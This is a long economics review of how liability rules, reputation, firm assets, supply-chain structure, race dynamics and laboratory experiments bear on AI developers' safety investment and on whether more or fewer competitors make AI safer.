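A dominant AI company could cite this analysis to argue for relaxing its liability, but the argument would be weak. It works only if high prices are causing people to use too little AI, and those prices have been falling. It also counts only harm to customers, although more use also means more harm to bystanders, who aren't buying the product. The analysis also finds that market power alone does not make a product more dangerous under strict liability, and this finding applies better to AI.

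### Reputation

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, concluded that the case for product liability is weak for a wide range of products, partly because market forces would often lead firms to make their products safer anyway. They treat liability to strangers separately. Market pressure on a firm to protect its customers depends on how much it loses when its reputation suffers, which depends on competition.

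A good reputation is worth the future profit it brings. Suppose a firm could save $6 per customer by neglecting safety, but would lose a year's profit from each customer if they found out. If it earns $10 a year per customer, it will take care. If competition from a very similar product cuts that profit to $4, it will neglect safety unless it also expects to pay at least $2 per customer in damages. Chen and Hua (2017), in *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, model firms that sell differentiated products and find that as the products become more alike, reputation matters less to each firm and the best level of liability rises.

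Adding competitors has a less predictable effect. Each firm has less to lose from a damaged reputation, but its gain from cutting back on safety also changes, so the best level of liability may rise or fall. There is some reason to expect it to rise for AI, because a developer that skips a fixed amount of safety training saves the same sum however few customers it has, but has less business to lose as customers move to rivals.

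Chen and Hua do not recommend full liability in every case, because customers also take precautions and may take fewer if they expect compensation. A company that is sure it will be compensated if its database is deleted has less reason to keep a separate backup.

Concern for its reputation can make even a monopolist take care. In a model by Ganuza, Gomez and Robles that Daughety and Reinganum summarise, customers who suffer an accident stop buying for long enough to make carelessness unprofitable. With liability, a shorter boycott is enough. But boycotting a monopolist means going without the product, which would be hard for a business whose software depends on one model.

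The public may also blame the whole industry for one firm's accident. Baniak and Grajzl, in *Products Liability and Competition Policy when Firms Share a Collective Reputation*, assume that customers know how dangerous the industry's products are on average but cannot tell one firm's from another's. A firm that makes its product safer then shares the reputational benefit with its rivals, so without liability every firm takes too little care. Concentration lessens this problem, because each of three equal firms gets about a third of the reputational benefit of its own precautions, while each of thirty would get a thirtieth.

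### Firms that cannot pay

All the liability rules discussed so far assume that the firm can pay what it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses judgment-proof firms, which can't. To a party with $30,000, liability for $100,000 is no worse than liability for $30,000. The party may therefore take on an activity that is too dangerous to be worthwhile, and may take too little care once it has. Shavell's example is an electric company with assets of $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage.

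The problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose that $40 million of testing would reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident from 10% to 2%. It prevents $80 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing. A developer with assets of $450 million faces this choice:

| | Saving from testing under strict liability | Saving from testing under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment without testing | 10% × $450m = $45m | 10% × $450m = $45m |
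| Expected payment with testing | 2% × $450m = $9m | $0 |
| Saving | $36m | $45m |
| Does it pay to spend $40m? | No | Yes |

Under negligence, a developer that takes proper care avoids all liability, so it gains more from taking care than it would under strict liability. With these numbers, a developer needs at least $400 million before negligence leads it to take proper care, and at least $500 million before strict liability does. The advantage of negligence depends on courts knowing what proper care is, which is hard for a technology that changes every few months.

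Firms' limited assets change the earlier comparison between one firm and four. Suppose a monopolist has $2 billion and the typical serious accident costs $2 billion. It expects to pay in full, so it spends $100 million on safety, which leaves $100 million of expected harm. If it is split into four firms with $500 million each, and accidents stay the same size, each firm expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm it causes and spends $25 million on safety. Total expected harm rises to $400 million. Dividing the fixed cost of safety among four firms doubles the harm, and their inability to pay in full doubles it again.

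Insurance could fill the gap, but poor firms have little reason to buy it. If the party with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne. A government can make insurance compulsory, which works well if insurers can observe how careful a firm is and set premiums accordingly. If they can't, compulsory insurance may do harm, because an insured firm no longer risks even the assets it has. In Shavell's model, fully insured firms take no care when insurers can't observe how careful they are. The case for compulsory insurance for AI developers therefore depends heavily on how much insurers can observe about them, and the insurance market provides some evidence on this.

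A government could instead require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. But as Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, that would exclude firms that could pay for the harm they should be expected to cause, though not for the worst case. In AI, it would also make the market more concentrated. Another remedy is to extend liability to wealthier parties who can control the firm's behaviour, such as the cloud companies that have invested in AI developers, to the extent that their contracts give them that control. Direct safety regulation works however poor the firm is, but the regulator has to know what to require, and a firm that complies still doesn't pay for any harm it causes.

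Even a very large company can be judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages it owes) if the accident is large enough. If a disaster would bankrupt any developer, breaking up the industry makes little difference to whether the developer responsible could pay for the harm.

### A model provider and its business customers

Most of this theory concerns a firm that sells a finished product, whereas AI often reaches people through a supply chain. Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models one. A single provider sells access to its model to several competing businesses, for example travel agencies that want a chatbot. The model lowers their costs but sometimes causes accidents, such as giving a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The travel agency bears the damage to its reputation and any penalty. The provider bears neither. They act in this order:

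1. The provider chooses how much safety training to do.
2. It bargains with each business separately over the fee.
3. Each business decides how much safety training to add.
4. The businesses compete for customers.

Training on more data makes accidents less frequent, with diminishing returns. The provider's data suits each business less well than the business's own data, but it helps all of them at once.

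Each business has a target level of safety and adds whatever the provider's training leaves missing. If the target is 1,000 units and the provider's training is worth 400, the business adds 600. If the provider raises its contribution to 700, the business adds only 300, and the chatbot is no safer. Further training by the provider makes the chatbot safer only once the provider's contribution exceeds 1,000.

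Rivalry raises the target above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take bookings from its rivals, so it gains mostly at their expense. By Tsoy's formulas, with five businesses whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical, a reduction in accident costs is worth 2.3 times as much to the business that achieves it as to the industry. Adding more businesses nevertheless lowers the target, because each one sells less.

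The provider may invest too little because it pays for training before it negotiates fees. Suppose that $10 million of training would be worth $15 million to its customers, and that the provider can bargain for half of any gain. It would get back only $7.5 million, so it wouldn't do the training. The customers would together be willing to pay the full cost, but each negotiates only its own fee, and the negotiations don't bring them together to fund the training. The provider invests less when it charges by the token, as developers usually do for API access, than when it charges a flat subscription.

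Minimum safety standards help in this model. A standard for the finished product raises safety if businesses don't already meet it, and doesn't lead the provider to invest less. A standard for the provider's AI model can lead businesses to do less to improve safety, but never by enough to reduce total safety. Very strict standards cut profits, so businesses might give up on AI or the provider might leave the market. Tsoy also assumes that the regulator can enforce its standards perfectly, which is optimistic.

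If a law moves some existing liability costs from businesses to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and nobody's safety investment changes. Liability can increase investment when it covers costs that no one in the supply chain was paying before, provided that training can prevent the accidents. Uncompensated harm to bystanders is one such cost, so making someone in the chain pay for it may matter more than which one pays.

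In an appendix, Tsoy extends the model to several providers. A business that can switch to another provider pays a lower fee, but safety investment stays the same. This implies that the number of frontier developers hardly affects safety. The extension has to assume some obstacle to switching, since otherwise price competition would leave the providers with no profit. It also leaves out an effect of dividing the customers among providers. In the main model, a provider invests more when it serves more businesses, because one round of training benefits all of them. Four providers with a quarter of the businesses each should therefore each invest less, as in the fixed-cost example. Final products would become less safe only where the provider had been doing all the safety training, because elsewhere the businesses would make up the difference. If businesses build on an open-weight model instead,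 no provider is paid to improve it, and total safety investment is generally lower.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist business that agree how to split revenue. The developer then makes the technology safe up to some level, and the specialist adds more safety after that. In this model, a weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe, because the developer knows the specialist has to meet the standard anyway and leaves the work to it.

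In the simplest version of the model, revenue depends only on safety. Suppose total revenue is twice the final level of safety, the companies split it equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

| Rule | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Final product at least 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
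| Developer at least 0.75, final product at least 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

A standard of 0.80 lowers safety by a fifth, even though the unregulated product already exceeds it. It also cuts the specialist's profit by almost four fifths, while the developer gains only a little. Standards for both companies raise safety by half and leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part. Laufer and colleagues find that a standard can reduce safety in a wide range of settings, as long as the developer would have invested something without regulation and the specialist would have made a profit.

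Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain seems especially important. If the companies fix the revenue split in advance, the developer gains nothing by saving the specialist the cost of compliance. If they negotiate the fee after the developer's safety training, the developer can charge for that saving. API customers generally buy a model that is already trained, which is closer to Tsoy's version, but a long-term revenue-sharing agreement would be closer to Laufer and colleagues'. A legislator who doesn't know which model applies can avoid the risk in both by regulating developers and specialists alike.

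Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The model covers errors that are common enough for developers to measure how much more training reduces them. Developers have no such data on a disaster that has never happened, customers cannot respond to one by gradually buying less, and a developer's assets limit the damages it could pay. The finding that market incentives produce a fair amount of safety therefore applies to harms such as bad advice from chatbots, but it is no reason to be confident that those incentives would prevent an attack on a power grid.

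### Stricter treatment of large developers

The models above take the number of firms as given, but safety requirements can change it. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) observe that the public and regulators watch an established AI company more closely than a newcomer. They also assume that making a model safer makes it somewhat less useful, for instance because it hedges too much, whereas Tsoy assumes that more safety training never reduces usefulness.

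A newcomer with less data can outperform an established company that must give up some performance to protect its reputation. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove this for linear regression, a simple kind of machine learning, in a model where each company chooses how to divide its data between labels for performance and labels for safety. Even if the established company has unlimited data, the newcomer needs only a finite amount to outperform it, provided the newcomer's safety requirement is less strict.

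With values chosen to resemble language models, the amount of data the newcomer needs at first grows in proportion to the established company's data, then in proportion to that data raised to the power 0.75, and finally stops growing. In the middle range, when the established company's data grows 16-fold, the newcomer's requirement grows only 8-fold. The newcomer needs more data when the two safety requirements are closer together.

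Exempting small developers from safety rules is often proposed as a way to help them compete. In the model, the exemption does bring in competitors, but they win customers because they sacrifice less performance for safety. Applying the same rules to everyone removes that advantage and protects the established companies. A legislature that wants both more competitors and equal standards would have to lower the cost of entry another way, such as giving newcomers access to data or computing power.

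## What models of an AI race say about the number of competitors

Models of an AI race assume that most of the reward goes to whoever reaches some level of AI first, and that a serious accident ruins every competitor, including the careful ones. In an ordinary market, a firm that comes second still has customers, and a firm with a dangerous product mostly hurts its own sales. In a race, a developer's precautions protect it only from its own mistakes, and they may keep it from finishing first.

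### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI:

1. Chance gives each team a capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
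3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Skipping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is a lot if capabilities run from 0 to 1 (µ = 1) and little if they run from 0 to 10 (µ = 10).

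Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own, so all n teams choose the same s. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain equals the cost when

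s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

When µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. A team that cut its safety by 0.01 would gain 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 from winning more often and lose 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005 from the added risk, so it has no reason to change. With five teams at the same safety level, the gain from cutting is still 0.005, but the loss is only 0.002, because each team would have won only a fifth of the time. They all keep cutting until s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. A team takes more risk when it has more competitors because its own AI is less likely to be the one that gets built.

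Enmity and the number of teams appear in the formula only as a product, so halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as halving the number of teams. With two teams and e = 0.5, the risk in this example disappears. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. Similarly, OpenAI promises in its Charter to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first (quoted in Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

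The results change when teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level in proportion to it, so weak teams cut the most. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams (µ = 2, e = 1) | Five teams (µ = 2, e = 1) | Two teams (µ = 5, e = 0.5) | Five teams (µ = 5, e = 0.5) |
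|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

The risk in this model is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Adding teams usually raises the risk. But when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding teams lowers the risk, from 3.0% to 1.3% in the table, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

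The result about information depends partly on the extreme assumption that a team with even a slight lead is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models races in which a small lead raises the chance of victory without guaranteeing it. It finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more decisive. In this model, revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, because rivals compete less if they learn they are far apart and harder if they learn they are close.

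### Teams that copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating an equilibrium. Teams race over many rounds. Taking safety precautions reduces a team's earnings and makes it slower than teams that skip them. Teams that skip precautions risk a setback that wipes out their earnings.

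When unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and a large prize is close, the teams as a group do better if all of them are safe, as long as the chance of a setback is above 33%. But safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if that chance is above 78% with two teams, 88% with three and 94% with five. Between 33% and the higher threshold, teams end up in a race that leaves them all worse off than if all were safe, and this range is wider with more teams. A single unsafe team can beat any number of safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

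If the prize is far away, the teams' earnings along the way matter more, and the number of teams can stop mattering. Han and colleagues include teams that start out safe and turn unsafe only after a rival does. Against such teams, an unsafe newcomer has an advantage for only one round before the others copy it. When nobody monitors the race, their formulas imply that this strategy of conditional safety tends to displace unsafe play once the chance of a setback exceeds the cost of safety divided by the market's revenue per round. With a cost of 1 and revenue of 6, the threshold is 17% with either two or five teams.

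Regulation can also backfire in this model. When the prize is close and the chance of a setback is below 33%, the teams earn more if they all rush than if regulators make them all act safely. But Han and colleagues count only the teams' own payoffs, so the argument against regulation is much weaker if some of the harm falls on people outside the race.

### Models from 2026

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects AGI to harm it more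 than help it. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm suffers from a rival's catastrophe whether or not it takes part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

The same critical number determines whether giving each firm more resources helps. With few firms, extra computing power can lower the risk because firms use some of it for safety, but with many firms it makes the race more dangerous. Adding a competitor can also help if it is a government project that puts safety before speed, since this could lead private firms to be more careful.

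Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a similar race. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on research that makes its AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. A lab will accept another month's delay only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. The required reduction is larger when there are more labs, because each lab takes into account a smaller fraction of the danger it creates and has more rivals to take the prize from.

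| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 11% | 53% |
| Three labs | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 81% |
| Three labs, each spending 25% on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 54% |
| Three labs, prize half as sensitive to speed | 8% | 49% |
| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| Three labs under a common limit on research | 0.06% | 6% |

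These figures are not forecasts, since Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets how much the prize depends on speed so that three labs spend half their computing power on research. The comparisons between cases are more informative than the risk levels themselves. Removing one of three labs cuts the risk by 22 percentage points, about as much as a fivefold increase in safety spending, while a common limit on all three cuts it by 69 points. By Gan's formula, a single lab would go as slowly as three labs under the common limit.

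The table is also based on the assumption that, at a given pace, the total danger is the same however many labs there are. If each lab adds its own danger, the pressure to hurry peaks at three labs, and with five it is no stronger than with two. Total risk still rises with the number of labs in Gan's calculations, which go up to five, because more labs could fail.

The number of labs would hardly matter if every lab published its discoveries immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would add to a danger it fully shared, so all of them would slow to the pace of the common limit. Actual open releases are delayed and leave out some of the research, so labs would still race to some extent.

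In Gan's model, labs offset part of the benefit of better safety research by speeding up. If safety knowledge grew 25% faster and the three labs kept their pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs speed up, raising the share of their computing power that goes to research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic about safety research. In their model, two firms watch each other and can speed up or pause at any time, and AI is dangerous only while the leader is ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, either can happen. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain because a firm that pauses to let safety catch up has a shorter wait.

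Fudenberg and Koh also come close to reversing Armstrong and colleagues' finding that secrecy can make a race safer. If firms can hide their newest models for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks it can build up a lead before its rival reacts. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once and cannot punish anyone, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. Frontier developers release models every few weeks and can respond to one another, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's version.

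Competition from a second firm may even delay a release. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), two firms decide whether to release a possibly unsafe product now or test it privately first. If going first wins enough customers, both may release too early. But if their products are similar and private tests reveal little, each may prefer to let the other go first and learn from what happens. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, because the firms would earn more in total if both released at once. The delay could still be good for people whom the product might seriously harm.

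### How well the assumptions fit the industry

So far, no release of a frontier model has ended the race. OpenAI had the largest share of enterprise API spending in 2023 but had lost that lead by 2025. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the rewards of winning may be smaller than racers think. An early lead might still last because of switching costs, self-improving models or, according to Choi and colleagues, data from users that improves the product.

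Labs still race a lot when a lead only partly decides who wins the prize. In Gan's main case, a lab a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, up from one third when all three are level. That advantage is enough to make three labs race at 50%. Halving the prize's sensitivity to speed lowers the risk slightly more than removing a lab does. Making it easier for customers to switch suppliers might therefore do as much for safety as a merger, without leaving them with fewer choices.

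Armstrong's assumption that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit is less realistic. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, and predicts that fierce competition will lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. An agent that deletes its customers' databases, for example, is both unsafe and a poor product. The paper finds that developers neglect harms that are rare and catastrophic, and cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Safety does reduce speed when it requires an extra month of testing that customers would never notice, but the trade-off is much less clear for the everyday reliability that most customers pay for.

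The models differ on whether leaders or followers take more risks. In Armstrong's model, the weakest teams take the most risk when each team knows only its own capability. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower always races, while the leader may pause to wait for safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), a study of 338 people, also found that players who were behind tended to take more risks. But a follower that hurries may be using technology whose dangers the leader has already encountered. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, a trailing state that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use the risky technology until it has caught up.

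When capabilities are public, the danger comes from the leader and depends on how close the second team is. More teams increase the danger only by making a close second more likely. Two evenly matched developers are therefore as dangerous as ten, and merging the laggards would not reduce the danger. The released models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are easy to compare on benchmarks, and their scores are close. On this account, the industry already has most of the pressure that more competitors would create.

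In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play a similar race in groups of three to five. The models did not consistently make more or fewer unsafe choices in larger groups either. This is weak evidence about companies, since some of the models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the game.

### Who disciplines the winner

In all these models, developers have a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on regulators or courts, because a disaster destroys what they stand to gain. In Armstrong's model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because the only drawback of precautions is a smaller lead over rivals, and an accident would leave the team with nothing. Fewer competitors means more safety under those conditions. Neither condition holds for the harms that have reached the courts so far, because precautions cost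 money even without a rival, and a developer can stay in business after someone outside the company dies.

A developer without rivals still weighs the cost of testing against the share of the harm it expects to pay for. If that share is small, it will skip worthwhile precautions.

In Gan's model, coordinated labs slow down only to protect their own future profits. The model excludes losses to everyone else, so even the 6% risk under a common limit could be far more than the public would accept. A common limit also needs someone to enforce it, since each lab would gain by speeding up again. The joint slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive proposed in September 2026 would face this enforcement problem.

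Choi and colleagues are unusual in modeling liability explicitly. They find that a monopolist releases its product at the right time for society only if the share of the harm it pays for equals the share of the benefit it captures. For example, a monopolist that keeps a third of the value its AI creates should pay for a third of the harm. If courts decide that developers owe nothing to third parties hurt by their users, a developer would pay for none of that harm and would release too early even without competitors.

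## What laboratory experiments show about competition, liability and care

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested the effects of liability and competition separately, with 936 undergraduates in laboratory markets where sellers could profit by cheating their customers.

A credence good is one whose seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Dulleck and colleagues give car repairs, medical treatment and software as examples. A driver who pays for a new part can't tell whether the old one would have lasted. AI is also a credence good, because buyers can't judge how much testing a model needed.

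### A market where buyers cannot judge quality

The students played in groups of four sellers and four customers for 16 rounds. In each round a customer had an even chance of needing an expensive version of the product, and otherwise the cheap one was enough. Only the seller found out which version the customer needed. The cheap version cost the seller 2 points to supply and the expensive one 6. An adequate version was worth 10 points to the customer and an inadequate one nothing. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points. Four points were worth a euro, and the average student earned €14 in an hour and a half.

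A seller could cheat by supplying the cheap version to someone who needed the expensive one, which the researchers call undertreatment. A seller could also supply the cheap version and charge for the expensive one. Dulleck and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of four conditions:

- Liability: the seller had to supply an adequate version.
- Verifiability: the seller had to charge the price of the version actually supplied.
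- Reputation: customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- Competition: customers saw four sellers' prices and chose among them. Without competition, the computer paired each customer with one seller, and the customer could only accept or refuse.

| Conditions in force | Customers who traded | Undertreatment | Average price paid | Possible gains from trade achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
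| None | 45% | 53% | 7.08 | 18% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 7.14 | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 5.35 | 13% |
| Competition and reputation | 85% | 64% | 5.80 | 14% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 6.44 | 16% |
| Verifiability, competition and reputation | 93% | 36% | 5.58 | 46% |
| Liability | 82% | impossible | 7.77 | 84% |
| Liability and competition | 99% | impossible | 5.42 | 92% |

Competition cut the price by about a quarter and brought in many more customers. Undertreatment rose from 53% to 73%, but this difference is too uncertain to count as a real increase, and Dulleck and colleagues find that, across all their markets, competition did not change how often sellers cheated.

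The prices help explain why. When competing sellers faced no other rule, the average price of the expensive version in completed trades was 5.73 points, less than the 6 points it cost to supply. At that price, a seller lost money by supplying it to a customer who needed it. Customers could compare prices but couldn't tell which sellers were honest, and about two thirds of the time they picked the seller with the lowest price for the expensive version.

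Liability raised the price by 10% when customers had no choice of seller. When sellers competed, it raised the price only slightly, from 5.35 points to 5.42, and the sellers bore the cost. They earned an average of 1.23 points a round, less than the 1.6 they would have received for staying out of the market. Companies in that position would eventually leave, so a market with full liability and fierce price competition may lose some of its sellers.

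Verifiability, which means that sellers must charge for the version they supply, achieved nothing by itself in the experiment, although theory predicted that it would work as well as liability. Sellers could have removed their own temptation to cheat by pricing the expensive version 4 points above the cheap one, which would have made the profit on both the same, but hardly any did. Their most common prices were 6 and 8, which gave them a profit of 4 points on the cheap version and only 2 on the expensive one. Together with competition and reputation, verifiability reduced undertreatment to 36%, but the gains from trade were still only about half of what liability achieved alone. The nearest equivalent in AI is a law that requires developers to report truthfully what testing they did but doesn't set a minimum amount.

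Reputation attracted customers but did not improve how sellers treated them, and Dulleck and colleagues suggest that it may have made customers too trusting. Earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran had found large benefits from both reputation and competition. In those markets every customer needed high quality, so customers could always tell when they had been cheated. In the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, a customer who needed only the cheap version could not tell whether the seller had been dishonest. The difference fits the prediction that competition will do more to prevent AI accidents that customers notice than dangers they can't see.

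The experiment is weaker evidence about concentration than about competition, because it compares customers who have one seller with customers who have four, and doesn't compare, for example, three sellers with eight. Dulleck and colleagues report that undertreatment hardly depended on how many customers a seller had: 54% with one, 62% with two and 45% with three, differences that could easily be due to chance. They take this as a sign that concentration had no important effect on behaviour. But a seller with three customers in one round still had three rivals in the next, and so had a large market share without much market power.

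In this experiment, "liability" meant that the software removed the option of undertreating, so no customer had to sue and no seller weighed the likely damages. Because the design guaranteed that sellers would stop undertreating, the informative findings are that customers came back, that they paid little for the protection, and that sellers supplied the expensive version to people who didn't need it only 2% of the time. Dulleck and colleagues warn that strict liability is hard to impose when a court can't measure the outcome or when the outcome depends partly on what the customer did. Both problems arise with AI agents, whose accidents depend on what their users give them access to. The experiment is closer to a perfectly enforced safety standard than to a lawsuit, so its result is best read as an upper limit on what liability could do.

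### Harm to people outside the sale

The victims in that experiment were customers. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) studied harm to a third party, a laboratory mouse. Participants in Bonn could take money and let the mouse die, or give up the money and let it live.

In an experiment by Falk and Szech, 46% of the 124 people who decided alone accepted a mouse's death in exchange for €10 or less, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*. In a market with one buyer and one seller, who bargained over up to €20, 72% of sellers were willing to let the mouse die. In a market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76% were. Falk and Szech also found that the price of a mouse's life fell steeply in the larger market. Whether people decided alone or traded mattered much less when the choice had no moral side.

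The comparison between the two markets is more relevant to concentration than the main result. Most of the change in sellers' willingness came from having a market at all. Going from one seller to nine raised it by four percentage points, which could easily be chance because only 36 sellers took part in the smaller market.

Even that change is disputed. Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, call the claim that markets erode morals unfounded and argue that the results support the opposite reading. The groups differed in more than the presence of a market. People who decided alone chose once, at a fixed price. Traders bargained repeatedly, which gave them more chances to give in, and each shared the responsibility with someone else. Either difference could explain some of the gap.

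Falk and Szech's sellers could spare the mouse only by refusing to trade. In Bartling, Weber and Yao's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), firms could instead choose between making a cheap product that harmed a third party and a costlier one that did less harm, and buyers could choose which to buy. Many firms and buyers in Switzerland kept choosing the less harmful product, which sold at a higher price. This held up fairly well when the researchers changed the market, including when they increased competition among sellers.

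Together, these two experiments give little support to the idea that having more sellers makes them less conscientious. They do suggest that sellers need a way to act on their conscience. The firms in Bartling and colleagues' experiment could recover part of the cost of behaving well because some buyers would pay for it. Buyers of AI can rarely tell which model is less dangerous to third parties, so they could seldom reward its developer in this way. Neither experiment tested liability, so neither can show whether a duty to compensate third parties would work as well as the duty to customers did.

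### AI races with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han, cited earlier for their finding about players who fall behind in a race, recruited their players online and paid them £2 plus a bonus of up to £5. Pairs of players ran rival technology companies for at least five rounds, and nine on average. In each round, a safe choice moved a company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and paid more. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

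Only a player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had planned to compare the two higher levels and found no difference. They added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the drop from 64% to 56% may not be entirely due to the higher risk.

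This looks like bad news for liability, since a much larger expected penalty barely changed behaviour. The rules of the game explain a good deal of it. Suppose the rival always chooses the unsafe option and the race lasts nine rounds. A player who stays safe loses the race and collects 5.4 points. A player who matches the rival ties and has 68 points at stake:

| Maximum risk of a setback | Expected points from always being unsafe | Points from always being safe |
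|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Even a 90% chance of losing everything doesn't make safety the better reply, because players can lose only what they have won in the race. This puts them in the position of a judgment-proof firm, which can't pay for all the harm it causes. A penalty that could exceed the prize would have tested liability better.

The rival's previous move was the best predictor of an unsafe choice. In one of the simpler analyses, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made an unsafe move. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, but this finding is less certain because the researchers hadn't planned to test for it and it was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Every race had two players and the same prize, so the experiment can't show whether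 more rivals or weaker rivalry would have changed players' choices. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment also didn't test how players act when third parties could be harmed.

A role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, in which four or more governments and technology companies race to build advanced AI, is closer to the real industry. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws its lessons from interviews with the game's three senior facilitators. These lessons may be a good source of ideas about how races go wrong, but nobody varied the game's rules to test their effects.

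### From students to companies

Students acting as sellers in the credence-goods market saved one euro each time they cheated a customer. In the market with none of the four conditions, 27% of sellers never cheated in 16 rounds, although nothing stopped them. This is a poor basis for expecting a quarter of AI developers to turn down millions of dollars. Company directors answer to shareholders, and a decision to shorten testing may pass through so many people that none of them feels responsible for it. Companies also have lawyers who estimate what an accident would cost, and regulators and journalists might find out about it. None of this applied to the students, so it is hard to say whether AI developers would cheat more or less often than they did.

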